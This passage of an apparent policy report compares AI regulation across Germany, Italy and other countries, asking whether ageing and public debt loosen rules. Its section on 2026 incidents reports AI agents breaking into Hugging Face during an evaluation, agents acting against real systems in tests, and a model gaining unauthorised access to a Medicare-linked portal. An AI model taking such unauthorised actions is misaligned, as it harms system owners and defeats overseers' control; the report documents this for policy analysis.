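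Wildberger also cited competition with other countries. He told the fair that the value of all American listed companies had nearly tripled in ten years while that of German companies had barely moved, and that AI was Germany's chance to catch up. He presented the changes to AI rules as part of a much wider deregulation programme, which also included looser sustainability reporting duties that would cover about 90 per cent fewer firms, and the abolition of 123,000 posts for company safety officers. A government cutting rules in so many areas may not need a special reason to cut those on AI.

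In Hannover, Gunther Kegel, head of the electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, wanted rules that would let German industry use its strengths in global competition. Peter Leibinger, president of the industry federation BDI, said costs in Germany were too high.

Kegel also demanded lower taxes and a leaner welfare state, which suggests that ageing could affect AI policy indirectly. German pensions and health care rely heavily on contributions from wages, so an ageing population raises labour costs and makes industry less competitive. Lowering contributions would mean cutting benefits or finding money elsewhere, while loosening AI rules costs the budget nothing. A government under pressure from industry might therefore loosen AI rules instead. This is the best version of the pressure explanation for Germany, but none of the ministers' statements directly supports it.

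Public debt explains Germany's push poorly, because Germany led the campaign even though Italy is much more heavily indebted. Merz was also promising tax relief in the same months, which a government desperate for revenue would be unlikely to do. However, a country's size and the strength of its industries also affect whether it leads within the EU, so leadership is a crude measure of how much each government wanted lighter rules.

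The choice of sector is better evidence of motive. If the motive were ageing, products that help nurses and doctors should have left the main regime first. Instead, the omnibus moved machinery, which Germany exports worldwide, and left medical devices under the main regime in Section A. A separate Commission proposal would move medical devices too, so the difference may not last. An exemption for manufacturing also fits either explanation, since factories are short of skilled workers too.

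One weakness of the competition argument is that the AI Act applies according to where a product is sold. A Chinese robot sold in Stuttgart has to meet the same rules as a German one, while a German robot sold in Brazil does not have to meet them. Strict rules therefore put German manufacturers at a disadvantage mainly because they sell more of their output in Europe than their rivals do, and because complying takes engineers away from other work. The clearer loss is to German factories that would get useful machines later or pay more for them. Light rules would increase economic activity in Germany by avoiding that loss, even if few firms would otherwise move abroad.

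Legal tradition explains the machinery arrangement well. If it were the cause, AI duties would be expected to move into product law and stay as strict. They have moved, but whether they stay as strict depends on what the Commission writes. Tradition does not explain the delay to rules for AI in hiring and credit scoring, or Wildberger's wish to let firms learn from their mistakes, which does not fit a system built on inspection before sale. Fear of falling behind the United States and China explains both more easily.

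By November 2026 the government's main worry was dependence on foreign suppliers. Merz called control over AI "a truly existential question" for Germany (Stanciuc, 2026, *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*). The following day the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, called combining German industry with AI a "mega chance" (Euronews, 2026, *Wirtschaftsministerin*). Stanciuc also describes an assessment by the Ifo institute, an economic research body in Munich, that listed skills shortages among the reasons Germany was not ready to benefit from AI. Under the pressure explanation, a shortage of workers is a reason to adopt AI, but in Germany the shortage is also slowing adoption.

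### Frontier models

Germany's campaign hardly touched frontier safety rules. The October 2025 paper contained one request about them, which was to consider more than the computing power used in training when identifying models with systemic risk. That change could loosen or tighten the rules, because a test of ability might exempt large but harmless models or cover small but dangerous ones. A year later, Japan's working group was considering a similar change while drafting new duties.

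EU legislators did not change the definition or the developers' duties. The law firm CMS (2026) notes that those duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to fine developers who breach them began a year later, as originally planned. The omnibus made one small change to the codes of practice that help developers comply. The Commission can no longer make a code binding across the EU, but it must publish its view of whether the code is adequate, and developers can still rely on an adequate code.

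The law that eased the EU's rules on deploying AI also strengthened enforcement of its rules for large AI companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, sets out the new powers of the EU's AI Office. The office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems, such as chatbots, that developers build on their own general-purpose models, as well as for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

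The German government has not set out its own detailed position on frontier AI safety in 2026. At the Berlin conference where he spoke of an existential question, Merz also stated a general principle, saying that AI must follow human values and that he saw no reason for haste at any price, according to the German portal freenet, *Merz* (2026). Because only the Commission supervises the most capable models, Germany can influence their regulation mainly through EU negotiations and the EU budget.

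The budget may be the more important of the two. Legislators promised the AI Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the promise depends on what governments and Parliament agree to spend. The office can reclaim its costs from companies that break the rules, but it first needs staff to find the breaches. If strained national finances weaken frontier safety rules anywhere in Europe, underfunding the office is a likely way for that to happen, and it would not require amending the Act.

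### Who supervises AI in Germany

Most deployment rules depend on national authorities, which member states had to designate by 2 August 2025, a deadline Germany missed. Its previous coalition had collapsed in November 2024 without passing the necessary law, and in April 2026 Wildberger said the new government had only recently sent its bill to the Bundestag, the German parliament. Ireland's comments in the Council working paper mention that Germany suggested a later deadline, or a pause before the EU took legal action against latecomers. Germany's delay had more to do with politics than money, though the coalition collapsed partly because of a dispute over the budget.

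The bill makes the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecoms, energy and railways, responsible for supervising AI. Wildberger stressed that it would apply EU law without national additions and would not complicate the existing supervision of products. He gave no figure for the agency's staff or budget.

The agency's size will matter most for uses such as hiring, where no inspectorate has experience of checking software. Machinery is largely the responsibility of inspectors in Germany's 16 federal states, who already enforce machine safety. They know how to test a guard rail or an emergency stop, but they need different skills to judge whether a camera system was trained on suitable data. Moving AI duties into machinery law spares manufacturers a second set of rules, but the states must still find and pay people who can enforce those duties.

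## Italy's national AI law and its data protection authority

Germany tried to change the EU AI Act in Brussels, while Italy, which is equally bound by the Act, passed a national law to supplement it. Law 132 took effect on 10 October 2025 and made Italy the first member state with a national framework law on AI, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025). The law left the EU's rules alone and added a few protections. The pressure explanation, under which a country with Italy's debts and low birth rate should be among the keenest to loosen AI rules, would hardly have predicted this. Italy's budget constraints do show in a clause that bars new spending on implementing the law.

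### Decisions that stay with people

Italy's AI law, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Parlamento italiano, 2025), lets AI assist in medicine, the courts and the professions but requires a person to decide. AI may support diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but the doctor always makes the decision, and patients have a right to know that AI is in use. In court, only a magistrate may interpret the law, weigh the evidence and issue a ruling. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only for supporting tasks. Their own intellectual work must predominate, and they must tell clients in plain language which systems they use.

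| | Italian rule | Compared with existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Take every treatment decision, and patients may know that AI is in use | Slightly stricter |
| Magistrates | Decide on law, facts and evidence | Much the same |
| Lawyers, accountants and other professionals | Use AI only for support and tell clients about it | Stricter |
| Employers | Tell workers about AI in cases that labour law already lists | The same |
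| Children under 14 | Need a parent's consent to use AI | Slightly stricter |
| Medical researchers | May reuse patient data without new consent after removing direct identifiers | Looser |
| People who spread harmful deepfakes | Face one to five years in prison | Stricter |

The rule on professionals could matter most as AI improves. The law doesn't say how to measure whether the professional's work or the AI's predominates. An accountant who checks a tax return that AI prepared from start to finish might break the rule even if the return is correct. Legal tradition explains this rule better than ageing does. Italy's professional orders have long controlled who may do such work and how, whereas a country short of workers would gain from letting one accountant serve many more clients.

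The looser rule on medical research covers public and non-profit bodies, research hospitals, and companies that work with them. They must notify the data protection authority, the Garante, and may start 30 days later unless it blocks them. An ageing country has an interest in medical research, but so does any country with a drug industry.

The new offence covers faked images, videos or voices that could pass as genuine, if someone spreads them without the consent of the person depicted and causes unjust harm. Prosecutors usually need a complaint from the victim. A sexual image marked as fake might not be covered, because it would deceive nobody. The law also lengthens sentences for people who use AI to manipulate markets or to deceive citizens and so stop them exercising their political rights.

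Parliament told the government to go further and create offences for people who neglect safety measures when they make, distribute or professionally use AI, if the neglect puts lives or national security in concrete danger. This is the closest Italy has come to its own frontier safety rule. Prosecutors could charge a careless developer before anyone is hurt, but developers would not have to run tests or file reports in advance.

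### No duties beyond EU law

Under Article 3(5), the law creates no obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the EU AI Act. A company that sells hiring software therefore faces the same requirements in Milan as in Munich, and a frontier developer has no additional duties in Italy. This seems to conflict with the duty on professionals to tell clients about the AI they use, since the EU Act doesn't require a lawyer to disclose an ordinary drafting tool. Perhaps Article 3(5) covers only duties attached to the technology, while the disclosure rule governs the profession. A court may have to settle the question.

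The European Commission had already objected to some Italian additions in a detailed opinion on the bill, issued on 4 November 2024. Governments must send the Commission certain draft rules before adopting them, so that it can check for new barriers to trade within the EU. It objected mainly to a preference in public purchasing for suppliers that keep data in Italian data centres, and to an article on labelling AI-generated content. Burelli (2025), a scholar of EU law, analyses the opinion and discusses four other possible conflicts with the AI Act.

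The final law contains no such labelling duty. It lets public bodies favour suppliers with Italian data centres, but only in line with competition law and the principles of non-discrimination and proportionality. Some of the pressure for a more open Italian market thus came from Brussels, which wanted to keep rules uniform across the EU, and was unrelated to Italy's debt or ageing population.

Italy's AI law mostly restates EU rules for companies that develop or sell AI. It is stricter on professionals and criminals, and looser on medical data.

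### A bar on new spending

Article 27 forbids "new or greater burdens" on public finances. Public bodies must carry out the law with the staff, equipment and money they already have. The only exception is €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 for the foreign ministry to test AI in its services to citizens and businesses.

The law sets up an AI platform to help doctors and other health staff with community care, the kind of service an ageing population needs most. The national agency for regional health services must design, build and run it without extra money. Italy is thus neither funding AI in care nor relaxing the rules on it. Under the pressure explanation, a government that can't afford to fund it would relax the rules instead.

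The law authorises up to €1 billion of investment in companies that work on AI, cybersecurity, quantum computing and telecoms, including larger firms that might become "national technological champions". But the money comes from an existing venture capital fund. The state will buy shares or similar stakes, which normally doesn't add to the deficit because it gets an asset in return. That makes equity more attractive than grants to a government with strained finances like Italy's. The law sets no deadline for investing the money, and South Korea plans to spend more than ten times as much on AI, chips and data centres in 2027 alone.

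The opposition Democratic Party voted against the bill partly because it thought the law lacked adequate resources, a complaint its group in the lower house, Deputati PD, made in a June 2025 briefing.

Clauses of this kind are common in Italy, whose constitution requires any law that costs money to say where the money will come from. Article 27 is therefore poor evidence that the government wanted weak supervision of AI. Whatever the motive, the clause still limits supervision, because a regulator that takes on new duties without new staff can carry them out only as far as its budget allows. The EU AI Act requires governments to give their AI authorities adequate money and staff, which a finance ministry can hardly guarantee while ruling out any increase. A later budget could still provide the money, since the clause covers only this law.

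The clause also came too early to be a response to higher borrowing costs in 2026, since the Democratic Party was already criticising it a year earlier. It reflects a permanent constraint on Italian governments, and that constraint cannot explain a change of policy at a particular moment.

### Two supervisors short of money or powers

Law 132 divides the supervision of AI between two government agencies. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) promotes AI and approves the independent bodies that test high-risk systems. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) inspects AI systems and can penalise the companies responsible for them.

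AgID and ACN have very different resources. *Relazione tecnica* (Governo italiano, 2026), the government's own assessment of the cost of the main implementing decree, admits that AgID is still short of staff and money and has repeatedly asked for more of both. It then argues that AgID can absorb the new work because it resembles what the agency already does. ACN's funding and specialist staff have grown steadily since its foundation in 2021, and it may employ up to 669 people in 2026. That figure covers all its work, including the defence of public networks against cyberattacks, and the assessment doesn't give the number who will work on AI.

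ACN's growth shows that Italy can fund an agency when it treats the work as a matter of national security. AgID's shortages therefore reflect political priorities as well as debt. South Korea's safety institute is also short of staff, although the country's finances are much healthier, so a small regulator does not necessarily mean a strained budget. But South Korea plans to raise its safety spending in 2027, while Italy's law provides for no increase.

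The government hopes that fines will help fund the two agencies. Under the draft decree, AgID would keep all the money from its own fines, and the money from ACN's fines would go first to ACN's AI work. But AgID can fine only for breaches connected with the testing bodies, which will be few. ACN can fine any company, but it needs inspectors to find the breaches. The assessment includes no forecast of the revenue.

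Italy's public debt does not directly affect the bodies that would supervise AI in finance. The Bank of Italy, which would supervise AI that banks use to judge borrowers, has an independent budget. The insurance regulator, which would supervise AI that sets the price of life and health cover, is funded by fees from the firms it supervises. A borrower wrongly rejected by a program will therefore have a better-funded supervisor to turn to than a job applicant, who will depend on whatever staff the national cybersecurity agency (ACN) can spare.

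### The unfinished decrees

The supervisors' inspections and fines still depend on implementing decrees, which the law required the government to adopt within twelve months, by 10 October 2026. The cabinet gave preliminary approval to two decrees on 10 June. These two cover the supervisors' powers, training, police use of AI, and civil and criminal liability, according to Sky TG24's *Governo, ok Cdm a decreti su IA* (2026).

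The decree on supervisors reached parliament on 3 July. In the letter accompanying the draft, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (Governo italiano, 2026), the minister for relations with parliament, Luca Ciriani, asked for an urgent review even though the Garante, ACN and AgID, which will have to apply the decree, had not yet given their opinions. Parliament's own opinion was due by 16 August, according to *AG 421* (2026), an account by the Italian software company noze. It is unclear whether the government adopted the final text before its October deadline.

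The draft sets fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, which are the EU's own maximums (Diritto Bancario, 2026). ACN could inspect companies without notice, but the procedure for inspections is left to another decree, which the prime minister would issue on ACN's proposal. The EU's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025, and Italy was still writing the rules for punishing it in the summer of 2026. Germany has far less debt and was no quicker, so slow lawmaking explains the delay at least as well as strained finances do.

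Teresa Numerico, a philosopher of technology at Roma Tre University, told a parliamentary committee in July that the system was cumbersome. She objected that AgID and ACN lacked adequate funding and the independence from government that the AI Act requires (Numerico, 2026, *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421*). The Act requires authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but it doesn't clearly rule out a government agency. It requires stronger guarantees for AI used by police, border guards, courts and election campaigns, and the draft gives the Garante supervision of those uses.

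### The Garante against OpenAI

The Garante began acting on AI before Italy or the EU had an AI law. On 20 March 2023 a fault in OpenAI's ChatGPT exposed users' data. The Garante opened an investigation after press reports of the fault, according to its later decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, which took the service offline there. OpenAI offered to cooperate, and on 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban. The company made its privacy policy easier to find and gave Europeans a form to refuse the use of their data for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

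In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that the company had failed to report a data breach, had not established a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had told users too little, had no system for checking their age, and had not carried out an earlier campaign the Garante had ordered.

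A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) depended on which country's authority had the right to decide. Under EU data protection law, a company that operates across borders answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian ban. The Irish authority recognised the subsidiary on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante formally charged OpenAI.

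The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date, and it had passed only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court disagreed, relying on an opinion by the EU's data protection board that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the change happens before the final decision. The court added that, under the Garante's approach, nobody could tell which authority had jurisdiction without first judging the nature of each violation.

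The judge never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, as the scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress in an analysis reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The Garante's findings therefore remain untested. The decision also lets a company change its main supervisor mid-investigation by opening an office elsewhere, much as American firms change the law that governs them by moving their legal home. This offers only a limited escape, because the Irish authority applies the same law and must cooperate with the other national authorities. OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to open an EU office. But Italy has lost the final say over a service that millions of Italians use.

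According to the judgment, a national authority can still take urgent provisional measures, so the Garante could probably impose another temporary ban like the one in 2023. It can also act where a case substantially affects only people in Italy, and it keeps its full powers over foreign companies with no EU establishment. In January 2025 it ordered the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. Later that year it fined the American maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million.

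Complaints about deepfakes led the Garante to act against users as well as companies. It issued a formal warning to people who generate content from other people's voices or pictures with services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, an app that produces fake nude images (Garante Privacy, 2026). The new criminal offence gives such warnings more weight.

The Garante has stayed active when money was short, as expected under the institutional explanation. Its biggest defeat came from the way the EU divides work between national authorities, which is unrelated to Italian debt. Law 132 leaves its existing powers intact, though the government gave most of the new work on AI to agencies it controls more closely. That choice limits the Garante's influence, but so far no minister has justified it on grounds of cost.

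### Protection, productivity and the omnibus

Ministers presented the law mainly as protection. After the Senate's final vote, the undersecretary Alberto Barachini spoke of an "Italian way" with safeguards against deepfakes, according to *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo*. When the cabinet approved the decrees in June 2026, the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, said that AI would support the police without replacing human decisions. Another undersecretary, Alfredo Mantovano, said that Italy was the first nation with a comprehensive national AI law, according to the news agency Radiocor. Italians are more worried about AI than people in the other three countries, so this emphasis probably helps the government politically.

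The law mentions productivity twice. It is an aim for the whole economy, linked to competitiveness and "technological sovereignty", and an aim for people at work. The law never mentions ageing, pensions or a shortage of workers. Its closest formal tie to public finance is that the Senate classed the bill as linked to the government's budget package. Governments use that label for bills that support their economic programme, so it shows that ministers saw AI as part of their plans for growth, but not that debt made them want lighter rules.

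Italy's part in the AI omnibus was also modest. It was one of 21 governments that sent written comments on a draft in February 2026, according to the Council of the EU's working paper. Seven of them, including Germany, explained their overall position in the space for general remarks. Italy left that space blank and commented only on particular passages.

Italy still gains from the result, because delaying the duties on high-risk uses gives ACN and AgID more time before they have to enforce them. A government that will not pay for more inspectors has good reason to welcome a delay, even if it never asked for weaker rules.

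## How the four compare with other countries

If ageing and debt push governments to loosen AI rules, the effect should also appear in countries other than Japan, South Korea, Italy and Germany. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, China, Taiwan, Singapore and India make a useful comparison because they differ widely in population age, debt and legal tradition.

### Eight other sets of rules

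The US Congress has passed no general AI law, and most binding rules come from the states. Texas bans AI applications that incite harm or violate constitutional rights, according to Sysart's *AI governance policy trends*. California and New York have passed laws regulating developers of frontier AI models.

The best guide to most of the other countries is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). It covers the laws, guidelines and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, as they stood on 30 July 2026. For the United Kingdom it lists sixteen relevant documents, of which only the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 are binding. Neither Act places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with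 the companies.

France and Spain apply the EU AI Act, so the AI omnibus has delayed their main deployment rules too. France hosts the model developer Mistral and joined Germany in asking for the delay. Spain set up a dedicated AI supervisor in 2023, before the Act became law, although its public debt is close to 100% of GDP.

China has no single AI law. CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions* describes layers of rules on data protection, copyright and AI. For many generative AI services, companies must pass a security assessment before offering them to the public and must label what they produce. Other rules limit how delivery platforms use algorithms to schedule workers and how online shops use them to set prices.

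Taiwan's AI Basic Act of December 2025 sets out principles without penalties, and its binding rules are in laws on particular sectors. Singapore relies mainly on guidelines and testing tools, though it bans deepfakes of election candidates. India's guidelines rely on existing law. Since February 2026, Indian online platforms have risked losing their legal protection from liability for users' posts if they fail to act on certain unlawful AI content. India also plans a database of AI incidents, with no penalties attached so that firms will report to it.

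### Light rules without pressure

India and Singapore have the youngest populations of the twelve countries, and both have light AI rules. Taiwan is ageing quickly but has the lowest public debt of the twelve, and it has no general law with duties for high-risk AI. These countries show that a government can choose light rules without being short of workers or money. They do not rule out an effect of ageing and debt elsewhere, since a young country may have its own reasons for regulating AI firms lightly.

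France, Spain and Italy are weaker evidence against the pressure explanation than they appear. All three have old populations, heavy debts and binding AI law, but they share one EU law that none of them could have repealed alone. Japan is the only country outside the EU near the top on both ageing and debt, and its deployment rules are very light.

Some of the world's youngest countries are drafting the strictest laws. Schwab and colleagues found that bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile would place binding duties on developers to evaluate models and assess their risks. We would expect this pattern if ageing led governments to loosen rules, but also if countries with few AI firms had little to lose from strict ones. Schwab and colleagues raise the second explanation but don't test it. None of the four bills had become law by the end of July.

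### A rank test

A rank correlation can show whether the oldest and most indebted countries have the lightest rules. It requires a score for each country's rules. The scores here count only law in force in early December 2026 and exclude guidelines, following the usual distinction between hard and soft law, which *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) also draws.

| Score | Deployment rules | Frontier safety rules |
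|---|---|---|
| 0 | Guidelines and general law only | No legal duty on developers to assess severe risks |
| 1 | Binding AI rules for a few uses, or in some states only | Duties that miss most severe risks, or that carry suspended penalties |
| 2 | Duties across many uses, with the main ones delayed or penalties suspended | Enforceable duties, mainly to publish plans and report incidents |
| 3 | Duties across many uses, in force with penalties | Enforceable duties to assess and reduce severe risks |

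In the next table, a rank of 12 means the oldest population or the heaviest gross debt. The age ranks use OECD and UN figures for the old-age dependency ratio, and the debt ranks use IMF figures. Countries too close to separate share a rank, such as Britain, Spain and China, which each owe roughly a year's GDP.

| | Ageing rank | Debt rank | Deployment score | Frontier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
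| Japan | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 11 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| France | 9.5 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Germany | 9.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Spain | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| United States | 6 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Taiwan | 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Singapore | 2 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| India | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The United States scores 2 on frontier safety rules because California's law is in force and reaches most leading American developers. China scores 1 because its security assessments deal mainly with content. South Korea's law covers severe risks, but the government has suspended the law's fines.

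Spearman's coefficient compares two sets of ranks. It runs from 1, when both put the countries in the same order, to −1, when the orders are opposite. The scores first have to become ranks as well. Japan has the lowest deployment score and ranks 1. The five countries that score 1 occupy places 2 to 6, so each ranks 4. The five that score 2 each rank 9, and China ranks 12. With x as a country's ageing rank minus the average rank of 6.5, and y as its deployment rank minus 6.5, the coefficient is

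ρ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Japan contributes 5.5 × −5.5 = −30.25 to the numerator, and China contributes −3.5 × 5.5 = −19.25. The other ten countries contribute 55, for a total of 5.5. The squares add up to 142 for ageing and 123 for deployment, so ρ = 5.5 / √(142 × 123), or about 0.04.

The pressure explanation predicts a clearly negative coefficient. With twelve countries, chance alone would produce a coefficient above 0.59 or below −0.59 about one time in twenty, so 0.04 is no sign of a relationship. For debt and deployment rules the coefficient is −0.29, which is in the predicted direction but weak. Frontier safety rules have a coefficient of 0.51 with ageing and 0.02 with debt. Countries with older populations tend to have stricter frontier safety rules, mostly because four of the five oldest belong to the EU.

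The deployment scores for China and Japan are especially doubtful. GIGA, a German research institute, places China among the countries with light regulation and Japan among the cautious ones, alongside South Korea, Germany and France. There is a case for both judgements. Many Chinese rules protect the state's control over information more than they protect patients or job applicants. An interviewee told Schwab and colleagues that firms in Japan take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The table shows the effect of lowering China's score from 3 to 1, and then of also raising Japan's from 0 to 2.

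| Coefficient | Ageing and deployment | Debt and deployment | Ageing and frontier | Debt and frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as above | 0.04 | −0.29 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| China's deployment score cut to 1 | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| China's cut to 1 and Japan's raised to 2 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Original scores, Singapore ranked lowest for debt | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Changing two judgements in the test takes the result from no relationship between ageing and deployment rules to a strong one, in the opposite direction to what the pressure explanation predicts. The result depends too heavily on those judgements to support a confident conclusion either way.

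The last row covers Singapore, whose gross debt is well over its yearly GDP. The government invests what it borrows and owns more than it owes, so its debt puts little strain on its budget. Ranking Singapore lowest for debt almost removes the negative link between debt and deployment rules.

### What twelve countries cannot show

France, Germany, Italy and Spain take their main AI rules from a single law, so the twelve countries provide only nine independent cases. Counting the EU once changes the coefficient for deployment rules to about −0.2 for ageing and −0.4 for debt. Ranking Singapore lowest for debt as well brings the debt figure to about −0.2. These are the results most favourable to the pressure explanation, but with nine cases, chance could easily produce them. The link between ageing and frontier safety rules falls from 0.51 to 0.26.

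These countries are large or well-known cases rather than a random sample, and most have an AI industry. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which compares eight jurisdictions, notes that a sample chosen this way cannot establish how common an approach is worldwide. A correlation across these countries at one date also cannot separate the effect of ageing from that of income, since the older countries are mostly richer.

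The test also measures how strict rules are, not whether governments have loosened them. Since the start of 2025, the EU has delayed its main deployment rules and South Korea has suspended penalties. The governments that relaxed their rules or shared in the decision include Italy, which has heavy debt, and South Korea and Germany, which have two of the three lowest debts of the twelve. India, Singapore and Taiwan had few binding duties to relax. Whether a government loosened its rules seems to depend more on whether it had passed an ambitious law than on the state of its budget.

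### What published studies have found

The main cross-country comparisons of AI regulation do not test ageing or debt as predictors. *Destined for Balance?* (Sun and Chen, 2025) compares the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia. It uses fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers grade how far each country fits a description such as "high income" and look for combinations that go with an outcome. Rich countries with strong research tended to spread the power to govern AI among local governments, companies and other bodies, while those with weaker research tended to concentrate it in central government. The level of ethical risk mattered less.

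Sun and Chen explain who governs AI, but we can infer little from this about how strict the rules are. American states have adopted some of the strictest frontier safety rules, while a central government can choose to publish only guidelines. The sample of eight countries is also very small for the method, because three conditions, each either present or absent, give eight possible combinations.

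Schwab and colleagues make a broader comparison, though they aim to describe rules rather than explain them. Of the 382 provisions they found relevant to general-purpose AI, 85 (22 per cent) were in binding law in force. The EU and Brazil together had 44 of the 85. Only the EU and South Korea had economy-wide laws requiring developers to assess the risks of their models.

They also scored the twenty jurisdictions on economic weight, defence, resources and computing power, diplomacy, democratic institutions and participation in international AI governance. This score, too, was a poor guide to how much binding law a jurisdiction had. Brazil came twelfth but had the second-largest body of binding provisions, while Japan came third and had none. Four-fifths of the public bodies that supervise AI in these places existed before they took on the task. This supports the institutional explanation,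 since governments evidently turn to the regulators they already have.

Studies of public opinion give a reason to expect countries with older populations to regulate AI more. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that support for regulation rose steadily with age in a survey of countries including Germany, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. After allowing for country, education and income, people aged 35 to 49 scored 0.18 of a point higher than the youngest adults, and people aged 65 and over scored about 0.6 higher. But, as with concern about AI, ageing would raise the average only slightly, by 0.06 of a point if a tenth of all adults moved from the youngest group to the oldest.

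Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) found in *Democracy and AI Acceptance* that people in more democratic countries accept AI less readily. That might lead democracies to regulate AI more, but governments do not always act on public attitudes.

### The incidents of 2026

Ageing and debt hardly changed during 2026, but much more became publicly known about what AI systems can do without permission. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In the same month, Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers reported that agents had acted against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

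Australia learned of its own incident in September, when OpenAI reported to the government that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal served a statistics service, according to White in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

The table lists the main steps that other governments have taken on frontier safety. Japan's planned duties and penalties belong to the same period.

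| Date | Government | Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California | Signs a law on large frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York | Signs a similar law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| July 2026 | Illinois | Signs a law that adds yearly independent audits | Audits start in 2028 |
| 20 October 2026 | G7 digital ministers | Chair issues a statement on frontier AI safety | Not binding |
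| 10 November 2026 | Australia | Announces duties, penalties and a regulator | No date for a bill |
| 10 November 2026 | France and other countries | Publish the Paris Declaration | Not binding |
| 30 November 2026 | United Kingdom | Proposes an international compact | Proposal for 2027 |

The three state laws share core requirements. California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, and protects employees who report dangers. New York's adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, according to ZDNet Korea. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

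California and New York passed their laws before the break-ins, and Illinois legislators must have written theirs before July. The EU's duties on developers of the most capable models are older still. The break-ins therefore cannot have started the move towards frontier safety rules, though they may have spread it to governments that had relied on voluntary cooperation.

Australia is the clearest example. Its government had planned to rely on existing regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to test models and advise those regulators, as the Australian Department of Industry's *Keep Australians safe* explains. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Frontier companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls throughout development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents,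 according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of its arrangements for AI cyber breaches. These included considering whether to make companies report misaligned behaviour, when a system acts against its developer's or user's intentions, and whether to introduce criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

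Even in Australia, the change had begun before the government knew of the breach. In a speech on 15 July, Albanese welcomed frontier AI investment and signalled that access to the Australian market would come with conditions, according to Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*. The Medicare incident probably made those conditions stricter and gave the government a public reason for them.

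The international response has been much less demanding. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. By September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was talking to his counterparts about an organisation for AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The October statement lists a high-level expert group only as an option, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The statement came from the meeting's chair, so it commits the other members to very little.

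*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. Canada, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere signed it, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026). The companies' support suggests that the declaration will place little burden on them. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to agree on a "Manchester Compact" covering human control of AI, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

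Governments have therefore promised far more since the incidents than they have enacted. Parliament could still narrow an Australian bill, as the Korean ministry narrowed the Korean Act's duties when it wrote the decree.

### Why such different states moved together

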